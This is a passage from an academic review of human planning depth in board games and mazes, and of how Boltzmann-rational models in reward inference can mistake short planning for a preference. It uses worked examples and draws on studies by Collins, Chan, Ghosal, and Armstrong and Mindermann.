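Here a measures progress towards the player's own goal. It is the length of the longest unbroken line the move makes, counting only lines that could still grow into a win. A piece that doesn't touch another of the player's pieces counts as 0, and a winning move gets an extra 1. The term b measures blocking. It is the length of the line the opponent could have made on the same square, minus a half because people tend to favour attack over defence. The half is not subtracted if the opponent would have won there. The last part favours central squares, which belong to more possible lines, and d is the distance from the centre (0 at the centre, 1 in a corner).

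The table gives scores for moves in a game in which four in a row wins. It leaves out the last part of the score, which adds between 1 and 2 to every move.

| Move | Progress | Blocking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes own four | 32 | 0.7 | 32.7 |
| Stops opponent completing four | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Extends own pair to three | 8 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Stops opponent's pair becoming three | 1 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
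| None of these | 1 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The model then chooses a move by applying the Boltzmann formula, with β = 1, to these scores. It almost never misses a win, and when the choice is between extending its own pair and blocking the opponent's, it extends its own about 89% of the time.

The standard Boltzmann model would use each move's true long-run value instead of a score for the next board, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a move makes two lines of three, each open at one end. The opponent can block only one, so the player will usually win. But the next-board score depends only on the longest line, so this move gets the same 8.7 as a move that makes a single line of three.

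### What first-time players did

Collins and colleagues paired up 302 people online. Each person played one round each of noughts and crosses and five new games, and the experiment covered 40 new games. Players had to spend at least five seconds reading the rules, could take as long as they liked over each move, and earned 50 cents for each win.

The researchers compared the 9,892 moves with the predictions of three models. The one-step model weighted its three parts equally and was not adjusted to fit these moves. The "expert" model searched about five moves ahead and judged each position by the whole board. The third model moved at random. The one-step model typically gave a person's move about 1.7 times the probability that the expert model did, and about twice the probability that the random model did.

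The researchers also fitted a mixture in which any move could come from any of the three models. The one-step model had the largest share in 37 of the 41 games and for 259 of the 302 beginners. The other 43 played more like the expert or random model.

A separate group of about 300 people watched videos of these matches and marked where the player should move next. Their answers were closest to the one-step model, and further from the expert model than from random play. The expert model often gave high probability to a few strong moves that a beginner would find odd. When its search showed that every move would lose, it spread its probability widely, while people still favoured particular squares.

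People who choose one move at a time may still imagine how a game will end. Before any play, 238 other people judged from the rules how likely each game was to end in a draw or a win for the first player. Estimates from about six simulated games, each played to the end by two one-step players, matched these judgements almost as well as the noise in people's answers allowed (R² of 0.81, against a limit of about 0.82). These people had at least a minute per game and could try out moves on a spare board. They may have imagined many moves ahead while only briefly considering the alternatives at each turn.

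### One step or three?

The expert model is a poor test of depth alone, because it also judges positions differently. Collins and colleagues therefore tried a three-step version of their own model, which keeps the same scores but adds what might come next:

three-step score = score of the move + ½ × best score available after the opponent's likeliest reply

This version accounts for the value of making two lines of three at once. After the opponent blocks one line, the player can complete the other for 32.7, so the move scores 8.7 + 16.4, or about 25. A move that makes only one line of three scores about 13 if the best follow-up makes another.

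The three-step version described people's moves only slightly worse than the one-step version, and the difference largely disappeared late in the game. The evidence therefore counts strongly against the five-step expert model but much less against looking three moves ahead. The researchers suggest that people may search deeper near the end because there are fewer moves to consider (with five empty squares left, there are only 60 sequences of three moves) or because the result feels closer.

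The one-step model also did comparatively badly in noughts and crosses, the one game that most people already knew. Practice may explain this, but the board is also so small that looking ahead takes little effort. The model also did badly in some games where completing a line loses. In those games, people who predicted the next move spread their answers more widely than either the one-step or the expert model, probably because avoiding a line requires keeping safe squares for later, and the length of the lines on the board gives little guidance about how to do that.

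Earlier maze experiments favoured short lookahead over one-step rules, which seems to conflict with these results. But those mazes had only a few rooms to choose between, and their designers made the nearby rooms equally attractive so that simple rules couldn't be used to pick one. In the board games, a one-step score already contains some information about the future, because a longer line is closer to a win.

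Collins and colleagues caution that their games were new but of a familiar kind. In their survey of people who judged the games, most had played noughts and crosses, experience of Connect 4 varied, and few knew gomoku, a five-in-a-row game. These people already knew that lines matter and that they should block their opponent's. A player new to this whole family of games might not be able to score positions this way, and how far ahead they would look is an open question.

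### What practice changes

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) studied a single game in more detail to find out how people change as they keep playing. Two players take turns on a 4-by-9 board, and four in a row wins. Collins and colleagues included the same game in their experiment.

The fitted model of a player scores a position by counting patterns such as pairs and threes, each with its own weight. It then runs a best-first search, assuming that both players choose well, and prunes moves that score much lower than the best one. The search has a fixed probability of stopping after each step. The model also skips some patterns at random to represent lapses of attention.

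The researchers fitted the model separately to each of 40 people. It predicted 40.8% of choices left out of the fitting, far more than guessing among the empty squares would. They then used the same model to extract three measures from people's moves:

- planning depth, the length of the best line of play at the end of the search
- the rate at which a person overlooks patterns
- the quality of evaluation, meaning how well the person's pattern weights track the true value of positions

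In the laboratory, 30 people played computer opponents over five sessions, for about three and a half hours in total. The researchers also obtained nearly 11 million games from 1.2 million users of a mobile app, and analysed the first 100 games of 1,000 users who had played at least that many. The table shows the change from the first session to the last for the laboratory players, and from the first 20 games to the last 20 for the app users. Most of these changes were calculated from the fitted trends.

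| Measure | Laboratory | Mobile app |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength (Elo points) | +90 | +90 |
| Planning depth (moves) | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Patterns overlooked (percentage points) | −5 | −2 |
| Quality of evaluation (correlation) | −0.03 | +0.05 |

Elo points, a scale from chess, measure playing strength. A gain of 90 means a player should take about 63% of the points available in games against someone of their original strength. In the laboratory, van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 Elo points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention, and estimated that changes in evaluation reduced it by about 7. Deeper planning alone would therefore raise the player's share only modestly, from 50% to about 55%.

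People played faster in the later sessions, so their deeper planning did not come simply from taking more time. The app data support the laboratory result in a setting where people played for fun, although users who stayed for 100 games may have learned more than those who gave up.

People can plan further ahead without playing better. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. Their estimated planning depth was about 0.6 moves greater with 20 seconds than with 5, but they played no better. They overlooked more patterns when they had more time, and the researchers think this cancelled out the benefit of planning further ahead.

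### Why the estimates of depth disagree

Van Opheusden and colleagues estimate a planning depth of four to six moves, even early in practice, while Collins and colleagues describe first-time players well with a single step. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the app data, planning depth grew by about 0.01 moves per game, so 20 games at that rate would add only 0.2 moves. People could learn much faster in their first few games, but more likely the two numbers measure different things.

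Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against taking their estimate of planning depth literally. Their model is noisier about later moves, so its plans are concrete for the first few moves and vaguer after that. It also often keeps searching after its choice has settled. When the researchers added a rule that stops the search once more thinking is unlikely to change the move, the estimated depth fell. They couldn't determine from people's choices where to set this rule, but estimated depth still increased with practice across the range of settings they tried. The evidence that practice deepens planning is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular depth. Fitting both models to the same people's first and fiftieth games would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

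### Search and pattern recognition

Researchers have long disputed whether strong chess players search deeper or recognise positions better. *Searching for answers* (2023) connects this debate to the four-in-a-row results. Kuperwajs and colleagues trace it to Adriaan de Groot, who in 1946 asked players to think aloud while choosing a move. He found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched, but the stronger ones were better at rebuilding a position from memory. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that players rebuilt legal positions better than scrambled ones, suggesting that they remember familiar patterns. Other experiments supported the search explanation. For example, counting backwards, which interferes with looking ahead, affected experts more than novices.

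The two explanations can both be right. Van Opheusden and colleagues asked 19 practised players of their game and 19 people who had never played it to rebuild positions from memory. The practised players were better at rebuilding the patterns that the model uses to judge positions. The researchers suggest that recognising these patterns quickly lets a player judge more positions in the same time, and so search deeper.

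### Learning where to look

Practice can also change what people think about without making them think much more. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, tracked these changes in a version of the click-to-reveal task from the resource-rational experiments. Each click costs $1 in the game and reveals a gain or loss of up to $48. These amounts tend to be larger further from the start.

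Their method compares a person's clicks with 79 planning strategies, grouped into 13 types, and infers which one the person most probably used in each round. It allows for mistakes in carrying out a strategy and for strategies not on the list. At first, one participant revealed two places next to the start before choosing a route. By the last round, she revealed three final destinations instead, which took only one more click but uncovered the places with the largest possible gains and losses.

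A measure of planning depth would show that she had started to look further ahead, but not that she had stopped looking at the nearby steps. One person's history can't show how common this is, but across participants, Jain and colleagues found that feedback made people's strategies change more.

### When people don't know the rules

The board game players could read the rules before they started. Someone who doesn't know the rules has to find out what actions do by trying them. Pressing an unfamiliar key may be the best move even if it loses ground, because the player learns from it.

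*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes interactive puzzles in which people have to work out both how the environment behaves and what the goal is. The puzzles are a test for AI systems, which are scored by how many actions they need compared with people. The count covers a player's first exposure to a puzzle and combines exploration (finding out the rules and goal) with execution (carrying out a strategy). According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games in a preview of the test, most of them successfully.

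These results show that people can often learn unknown rules by acting, but not how far ahead they plan. Two players might each take ten actions, one using six to learn what the keys do and four to reach the goal, the other learning the rules in two but taking eight to reach the goal because of a badly planned route. Giving some players the rules in advance would separate learning from planning, since any unnecessary actions they still took would mostly come from poor planning.

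Knowing the rules is also different from having practised them. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people had practised the same rules on dozens of grids and had no opponent to predict. They seemed to plan further ahead than these first-time players, but that is compatible with shallow search the first time someone plays a board game.

### Explaining a beginner's mistake

A single bad move rarely shows why a beginner made it. Someone who misses the chance to make two lines of three at once may not have looked past the next board, or may have looked at that board without knowing that two lines are much better than one. A player who knows the pattern can find the move by looking one step ahead.

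Better play after practice is also ambiguous, because players may be searching deeper or judging positions differently. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) proposes measuring how people move from greedy choices to better ones in three games, including a small version of Othello. Beginners at Othello may capture as many discs as possible. A player who learns that keeping good moves available matters more will play differently without searching deeper.

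Changing one part of a model at a time can help separate the effects of search depth and evaluation. The comparison between one-step and three-step players scored moves the same way for both, so it tested only depth, and it only slightly favoured the shallower search. The four-in-a-row model estimated evaluation separately from depth. Evaluation improved with practice among app users, who started out worse at it, but not among laboratory participants. Poor evaluation is therefore part of the problem for at least some beginners.

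Misunderstanding the rules can also look like bad planning. In pilot tests, some of Collins and colleagues' participants were unsure which directions counted as a line, so the researchers added a sentence to the rules of games in which all directions counted. In 12 of the 41 games, at least one player could not win with some kinds of line. The one-step model takes these restrictions into account, and it was the main component in all but four of the 41 games, so it was the main component in at least eight of these 12. This suggests that most people followed the rules, although a player who ignored a restriction would often have made the same moves. Asking people to point out a winning line before they play would test their understanding more directly.

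A player needs only one step of lookahead to find an immediate win or an obvious block, so limited planning depth can't explain missing one, though lapses of attention or low effort can. Collins and colleagues think people may have missed such moves on crowded boards.

Some evidence suggests that effort matters. When their opponents offered a draw, players took into account how long the game was likely to continue and how much fun it seemed, as well as their chance of winning. Among people who had only watched a match, ratings of how fun the game was hardly agreed. The researchers suspect these people put in less thought because, unlike those who rated games before any play, they didn't have to wait a minute before answering.

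Varying the payment for a win would test this more directly. If beginners stopped missing immediate wins when more money was at stake, low effort would be the likely cause of those misses. If they also began to find moves that require looking three steps ahead, they could already search that deeply and had chosen not to.

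## How the Boltzmann model turns a planning limit into a preference

A beginner's bad move can come from a short search, poor judgement of positions, carelessness or a misread rule. An observer who uses the Boltzmann model treats all of these as random slips. That works for an occasional mistake, but when someone makes the same mistake every time, chance becomes a poor explanation, and the observer concludes that the person wanted the result.

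### The argument

Four claims together lead to this error:

1. People's departures from the best course are systematic. The same person tends to make the same mistake in the same situation.
2. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action depends only on its true value and the true values of the alternatives, not on how hard those values are to work out.
3. For a given reward function, the model treats each choice as independent of the person's earlier choices.
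4. The observer doesn't know the reward function, and shifts belief towards whichever one makes the observed choices more probable.

Under the true reward function, the Boltzmann model assigns a low probability to a mistake each time a person repeats it. The observer multiplies these probabilities, so a reward function that makes the mistaken choice a good one soon fits far better than the true one.

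There is good evidence that people make systematic mistakes, but it doesn't cover all their mistakes. Volunteers studied by Huys and colleagues stopped thinking past large losses even when this cost them money, and a person who leaves a wall out of their mental picture of a maze will plan through that wall every time. Other errors look random. Models of the gem puzzles fitted people's behavior better when they included occasional random moves, and the four-in-a-row model needed to include lapses of attention. The Boltzmann model suits these random-looking errors much better than the systematic ones.

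*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* describes a significant limitation of the Boltzmann model, which is that it ignores how hard a plan is to find. The paper illustrates this with two mazes. In the first, a person choosing between an orange star and a blue star goes to the orange one. In the second, the best route to the orange star isn't any longer but is harder to find, and the same person goes to the blue star. The true values are the same in both mazes, so the Boltzmann model has to give each star the same probability in both.

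*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) focuses on the Boltzmann model's assumption that choices are independent. In its example, a person has three routes to work and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is better. An observer who knows the person's reward function and uses the Boltzmann model still confidently predicts route B for the fifth day, because past choices don't change the prediction. Laidlaw and Dragan treat the reward function as known, but if the observer has to infer it, the same four days become evidence that the person likes something about route A.

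### A maze with two exits

Suppose a maze has a near exit 2 steps away with a prize of 4 points, and a far exit 6 steps away with a prize of 10. A visitor loses half a point with each step, so the near exit is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and the far exit 10 − 3 = 7. A visitor who plans only four steps ahead doesn't count the far prize. They compare 3 with −2, the points lost in four steps towards the far exit, and take the near exit.

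The observer knows the maze and the worth of the near prize, but thinks it equally likely that the far prize is worth 10 or only 2. If it is worth 2, the far exit is worth 2 − 3 = −1 overall. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives

P(near exit | far prize worth 10) = 1 / (1 + e⁷⁻³) = 0.018

P(near exit | far prize worth 2) = 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁻³) = 0.982

The second probability is e⁴ (about 55) times the first. After one visit, the observer therefore puts the odds at 55 to 1 that the far prize is worth only 2. After three visits, the odds are 55 × 55 × 55, or about 160,000 to 1. A helper that relied on this conclusion would guide the visitor to the near exit, where they would earn 4 points fewer than at the far one.

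Letting the observer estimate β instead of assuming that it is 1 slows the error down but doesn't reverse it. If the far prize is worth 10, which is the true value, the near exit is the worse choice, so no β makes its probability greater than one half. The probability reaches one half only when β is 0, which treats the visitor as choosing at random. If the far prize is worth 2, a large β makes the near exit almost certain. An observer who compares the two values, each with its best-fitting β, therefore still favors the wrong one by about 2 to 1 after one visit and 8 to 1 after three.

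The table shows each observer's odds (to 1) in favour of the far prize being worth 2, given that the visitor takes the near exit every time.

| Observer's model | 1 visit | 3 visits | 10 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 55 | 160,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 55 |
| Boltzmann, best β for each possibility | 2 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Four-step planner | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An observer who knows that the visitor plans four steps ahead keeps the prior odds on whether the far prize is worth 10 or 2, however many times they watch the visitor choose, because the visitor would compare 3 with −2 in either case.

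Now suppose the far exit is moved to 4 steps away. It is now worth 10 − 2 = 8, the visitor's search reaches it, and they take it. The Boltzmann observer gives this choice a probability of 0.993 if the prize is worth 10 and 0.047 if it is worth 2, so this choice favours 10 by about 21 to 1. The visitor appears to have changed their mind about the prize, although their tastes and way of planning are the same. If the observer assumes that tastes are fixed and combines this visit with the three earlier ones, the odds still favour the wrong value, 2, by about 7,800 to 1.

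An observer who considered every possible value could avoid the contradiction for a while. If the far prize were worth 5.5, the far exit would be slightly worse than the near one at six steps and slightly better at four. But if someone then raises the near prize to 8, the visitor will still choose the far exit at four steps, because 8 is more than 7. That choice makes sense only if the far prize is worth more than 9, while the visits to the original maze made sense only if it was worth less than 6. The observer then has to either conclude that the visitor's tastes changed or lower β and treat some of the choices as mistakes.

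### Simulated people with known rewards

This error is hard to measure in real people because their true reward functions are unknown. In 2021, Chan and colleagues therefore simulated people with reward functions they had chosen, and checked whether an observer recovered those functions. Their study is still the main one on how different planning flaws affect reward inference.

They simulated several flaws, including two that they call myopia: excessive discounting and a depth limit like that of the visitor with the two exits. They use the word for any neglect of later rewards, not only for choosing by the next step's reward.

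The first tasks were 20 small networks with random connections. Each had ten states and two actions, and each action led to one of two next states. Three states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 moves and then applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any error came from the model of the person and not from approximation in the calculation.

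Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function. A confident correct answer scores close to 0. An observer who considered all 64 reward functions equally likely would score ln 64, or 4.16, and a confident wrong answer scores much worse than that. In the maze with two exits, the observer starts with a log loss of 0.69, and one visit raises it to 4.02.

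The simulated people's flaws were often systematic, and an observer who treated them as Boltzmann choosers with β = 10 inferred their rewards very badly. Using this wrong model reduced accuracy far more than switching from one flaw to another did when the observer had the right model. In some cases, the observer would have done better by ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. The wrong model also greatly harmed inference in a driving simulation.

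A second set of tasks used a five-by-five grid of ice with holes to avoid and two rewards to collect. In one case, the simulated person walked to a nearby reward at the bottom of the grid. A Boltzmann chooser would do this only if the reward at the top was not much larger, so the observer concluded that it wasn't. But a person who planned four steps ahead or fewer would not have seen the top reward, so it would have played no part in the choice.

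Setting β = 10 probably made the damage worse. In the maze with two exits, a single visit would then give odds of e⁴⁰ to 1, which no realistic amount of later evidence could overturn. The comparison therefore combines two errors, assuming the wrong kind of planner and being too confident in that assumption.

### An approximate model of the flaw

An observer will rarely know exactly how many steps ahead someone plans. Chan and colleagues tested observers who knew what kind of flaw a person had but not how strong it was, and these observers often did much better than those who assumed the Boltzmann model. Observers who mistook one form of myopia for the other, a depth limit for discounting or the reverse, also did better than the Boltzmann observers.

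The two exits show why. An observer who assumed that the visitor planned two, three or five steps ahead instead of four would also leave the odds unchanged, because none of these searches reaches the far exit. An observer who wrongly assumed a discount factor of 0.5, with β = 1, would shift the odds by a factor of only about 1.03 after a visit, because such heavy discounting gives a prize six steps away little effect on the choice, whatever it is worth. Both observers correctly expect the visitor to neglect the far exit and disagree only about the reason.

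An approximate planning depth is good enough only if it covers the same important rewards as the person's actual depth. An observer who assumes a depth of six steps is off by only two, but makes the same mistake as one who assumes unlimited planning.

### When short planning reveals more

Chan and colleagues also found that a flawed planner can reveal more about its reward function than a perfect one, if the observer models the flaw correctly. In the random networks, every kind of flaw except a distorted perception of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative than perfect planning.

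A perfect planner acts the same way under all reward functions that share the same best course of action, so an observer can't tell those functions apart by watching it. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0 and another gives a reward of either 1 or 2. A perfect planner always takes the second option. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if the reward is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so an observer can infer the size of the reward from how often the chooser makes mistakes.

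Short planning can have a similar effect without any randomness. In one of the ice grids, the larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller is worth either 1 or 0. A perfect planner always takes the longer way round a hole to the larger reward. A person who plans five steps ahead goes to the smaller one if it is worth 1, so an observer can tell from their path whether it is worth 1 or 0.

The driving simulation gave the clearest numbers. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which contains two slower cars, while keeping up speed. The observer knows exactly how far ahead the driver plans and must infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. Giving all four weights equal probability would produce a log loss of ln 4, or about 1.386.

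| Planning horizon | Log loss | Similarity of a second estimate to the true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight on speed, so the observer did no better than guessing. With the shorter horizons, drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, and the others merged. The log losses are roughly what we would expect if this behaviour split the four weights two and two at a horizon of 3, and one and three at a horizon of 5. The last column comes from a different inference method, which estimates all the weights instead of choosing between four candidates. A similarity of 1 means the estimated weights are in the correct proportions.

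Short planning makes behaviour depend more on nearby rewards and less on distant ones, so whether it is more informative than full planning depends on which rewards the observer wants to know about. In the maze with two exits, a full planner who took the far exit would reveal that the prize there was valuable, but the four-step visitor reveals nothing about that prize, even to an observer with a perfect model.

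### How much a fitted β helps

Researchers often set β to 1 or another convenient number. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether fitting β to the person first helps, even when the person's errors don't follow the Boltzmann model.

Simulated people walked across a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, in which each of four colours had its own reward. The myopic walkers discounted future rewards too heavily and chose their moves by applying the Boltzmann formula to the discounted values. The observer first watched each walker pursue four known reward functions, five times each, and chose the β that fitted best. To infer an unknown reward function, the observer then watched five more walks and chose among about 1,000 candidates.

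The researchers measured how much a person would lose by following the inferred rewards instead of the true ones. For myopic walkers, a fitted β led to smaller losses than β = 1. In a test that combined myopia with a tendency to care only about the best moment of a walk, fitting β cut the loss from 37% to 11% of the possible gain over random walking. With a perfect model of the walker, the loss was 5%, within the margin of error of the fitted result. In other tests, the gap between the fitted and perfect models was often large.

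Most of the benefit of fitting β seems to come from not setting it too high. When Ghosal and colleagues lowered the default β from 1 to 0.5, it did almost as well as the fitted one, and when they raised it to 5, it did worse. They also proved that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as β rises. In the maze with two exits, the probability of the near exit is 0.018 at β = 1 and about 0.0003 at β = 2. But if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones at any β. They therefore recommend erring toward a low β. In their tests, a β that was too low made the estimated rewards less accurate but hardly affected the routes that followed from them.

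Assuming a low β only delays a systematic error. With β = 0.1, the observer of the two exits needs 30 visits instead of three to reach odds of 160,000 to 1.

A model can also fit behaviour well and still lead to poor inferences about reward. When walkers had a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model could reproduce their behaviour closely, and the best β was almost the same for every reward function. Yet an observer using this model inferred rewards less accurately than one with a perfect model of the walker. With that discounting, a reward on the fifth step counts for one ten-thousandth of its value, and every reward function the researchers tried explained the behaviour about equally well. An observer who checked only how well the model predicted the walkers' steps would not have noticed a problem.

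These simulations cover discounting, not a depth limit. A depth limit makes calibration harder because no single β describes a person who plans reliably up to four steps ahead but no further. Suppose an observer calibrates β in mazes where every exit is within four steps. The visitor makes no mistakes, so the fitted β is high. In the maze with two exits, β = 3 would then produce odds of 160,000 to 1 after a single visit. If the observer instead calibrates in mazes where the best exit is always six steps away, the fitted β is 0, and the observer will ignore all the visitor's choices, including the informative ones between nearby exits.

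Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who were told the reward for each colour and then had to steer across the grid. Inferences from their routes were better with a fitted β than with β = 1, but inferences from their choices between two finished routes were not, because they made those choices almost perfectly. The steering was deliberately difficult, since the game ran at six steps a second and anyone who didn't press a key kept sliding in the same direction. The study therefore shows that fitting β helps with errors of control under time pressure, but it provides little evidence about errors of planning.

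### The case for the Boltzmann model

The best argument for the Boltzmann model is that one simple formula covers many kinds of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues show that it can interpret demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections to a robot's movement, spoken instructions, praise and punishment, and the decision to switch a robot off. In each case the observer specifies the options the person had and the behaviour each option stands for. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen a robot that stops over one that carries on. Because the formula is the same in every case, the observer can combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities. A model of limited planning would need a separate account of how people think about each kind of choice.

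Some of these choices require little planning. If the visitor sees both complete routes, with every step and prize marked, they can compare the totals without searching and will choose the far exit. The Boltzmann observer then correctly favours the far prize being worth 10, at odds of 55 to 1. Asking people to compare complete routes is therefore a practical way to avoid the error, but they can still neglect the later part of a long route that they see in full. Ghosal and colleagues also found that even a perfect model recovered rewards from myopic comparisons over only a narrow range of discount factors.

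The model also works well when errors are random. A visitor who understood the whole maze, and whose errors followed the formula with β = 1, would take the near exit on about 2 visits in 100. The visitor would go to the far prize on the other 98, so the observer would have no doubt that the visitor preferred it. Practised people fit this description better than beginners do.

Jeon and colleagues' framework can represent a planning limit. The observer normally assumes that someone demonstrating a route has chosen from all possible routes. If the observer leaves out the routes the person never considered, choosing the near exit no longer counts as rejecting the far one. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that observers may be wrong about which options the person considered, which can make their inferences worse. The problem therefore comes less from the exponential formula than from the assumption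 that people compare the true values of every option. Collins and colleagues used the same formula to describe beginners at board games, but applied it to a score for the next board.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny, carefully chosen error in the model of a person can make the inferred rewards badly wrong. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model. One of those conditions is that the person's choices respond to every part of the reward function, so this bound doesn't apply to the four-step visitor, whose choices don't respond to the far prize at all.

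These arguments make the Boltzmann model a reasonable default when an observer knows little about how someone chooses and the rewards that matter are easy to find. They are weaker when the person is new to a maze, because the observer has good reason to expect the person to repeat mistakes. Jeon and colleagues themselves warn that a robot with the wrong model of a person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

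### What later work has added

The 2021 and 2022 studies by Chan, Ghosal and their colleagues rely almost entirely on simulated people. Later work has extended the argument to other mental limits and, more recently, to human behaviour.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tested the standard method on a simulated driver who tends to overlook ice on the road. This driver's limitation is a simplified picture of the task rather than a short search. The observer could adjust β, a rate of purely random actions, the discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice. Even the best combination reproduced the driving poorly. The simulated driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the fitted one crossed mostly the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The researchers looked for a scenario in which the standard method would fail,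 so the result shows that the failure is possible, not that it is common.

Another approach is to let β vary with the situation. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model using people's choices between pairs of its outputs. The method gives less weight to choices that a bias has probably affected. In the maze with two exits, an observer who set β to 0 whenever the far exit was more than four steps away, and kept it high otherwise, would make no mistake about the prize. But to choose β this way, the observer would have to know how far ahead the visitor plans, and so would still need a model of the visitor's planning.

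*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the two problems more directly. It keeps the Boltzmann formula for inconsistent choices, but applies it to values that allow for discounting and for planning only one step ahead. Its subjects are language models, so the results don't show how well the method would work for people. Rawat and Rust noted in August 2026 that relatively little work had yet been done on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality.

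The most recent evidence from human behaviour suggests the error may be modest in some tasks. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, compared a standard method with one that allows people to look different distances ahead in different situations. They used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. Allowing for limited foresight raised the share of actions predicted correctly from 55% to 65% on the road crossing and from 63% to 72% in the driving game. Yet the two methods inferred similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86. Repeated runs of the same method agreed only slightly better, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.88.

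So a poor model of planning doesn't always lead to a very different estimate of what people want. But nobody knows these people's true reward functions, so the two methods could agree and both be wrong. In both tasks, the main danger was also a collision only seconds away, which even a short search would find. The new method also accounted for rewards beyond each planning depth by using a learned estimate of their value. The visitor with the two exits has no such estimate, and the prize that matters most lies beyond their search.

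## Whether a planning limit can be told apart from a preference

An observer who knows how far ahead a visitor plans won't mistake a short search for a lack of interest in a distant prize. But observers rarely know this, and usually have to infer it from the same choices they use to infer the visitor's tastes. Those choices depend on both a planner and a reward function, and many combinations of the two lead to exactly the same behaviour.

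### Many pairs, one set of choices

Suppose a museum visitor values a painting at 10 points and a coffee at 3, but looks only one room ahead. On the ground floor, a café is one room to the left and a painting is two rooms to the right, so the visitor goes left for coffee. Upstairs, an equally good painting is one room to the right and a café is two rooms to the left, so the visitor goes right. The table shows this visitor's planner and reward function, followed by three other pairs that predict the same moves.

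| Planner | Reward function | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|
| Looks one room ahead and picks the best | Painting 10, coffee 3 | Lead the visitor to the painting on both floors |
| Follows a fixed list of moves | Everything is worth 0 | Anything, because nothing matters |
| Picks the best next move | 1 for each move the visitor makes, 0 for any other | Leave the visitor alone |
| Picks the worst next move | −1 for each move the visitor makes, 0 for any other | Steer the visitor away from whatever they choose |

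Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how to construct the last three pairs for any behaviour. They assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and makes the moves the person would make. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

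Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They then argue in three steps that the simplest pair need not be the true one.

First, a program that describes a planner and a reward function needs only a short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function and produce the person's behaviour. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. Second, the artificial pairs come very close to this minimum. For example, the third pair in the table is just the list of moves plus "give a point for each of these, then pick the move with the most points". Third, a reasonable pair is more complex, because a description of the visitor's real tastes and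 planning limit contains information about which moves were mistakes, and a list of moves does not.

We can't even tell from simplicity whether the visitor likes the painting. If we reverse both the rewards and the planner in the true pair, the painting is worth −10, the coffee is worth −3, and the visitor looks one room ahead and picks the worst option. The behaviour stays the same, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program.

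The third step depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and make their claim only for "reasonable" languages, a term that still has no agreed definition. Their claim about simplicity is therefore less rigorous than their proof that behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

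Armstrong and Mindermann would agree that nobody seriously believes in a visitor who picks the worst room. They argue that we reject such a visitor because of what we assume about people, since no observation could rule the visitor out. They call these assumptions normative, and they note that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, which suggests that people share many of them. The planning experiments also rest on such an assumption, because researchers who conclude that someone stopped searching after three steps have assumed that the person wanted the points.

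Armstrong and Mindermann also consider whether resource-rational models, which treat apparent mistakes as the best use of limited thinking, could supply the missing assumption. They doubt it, because the approach seems extremely difficult to carry out in practice and would assume that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In practice, observers avoid these strange pairs by assuming a planner. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors in that assumption are harmless. In their setting, an observer sees unlimited behaviour and finds a reward function that would produce it under the assumed planner. An error is harmless if the inferred reward function always ranks every possible policy in the same order as the true one.

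By this standard, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong β. The formula contains only the product of β and an action's value, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. An observer who assumes β = 1 for a person whose β is 2 will infer rewards twice their true size but in the right order. This is consistent with the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, where a high β did harm, because the simulated walkers made errors that didn't follow the formula.

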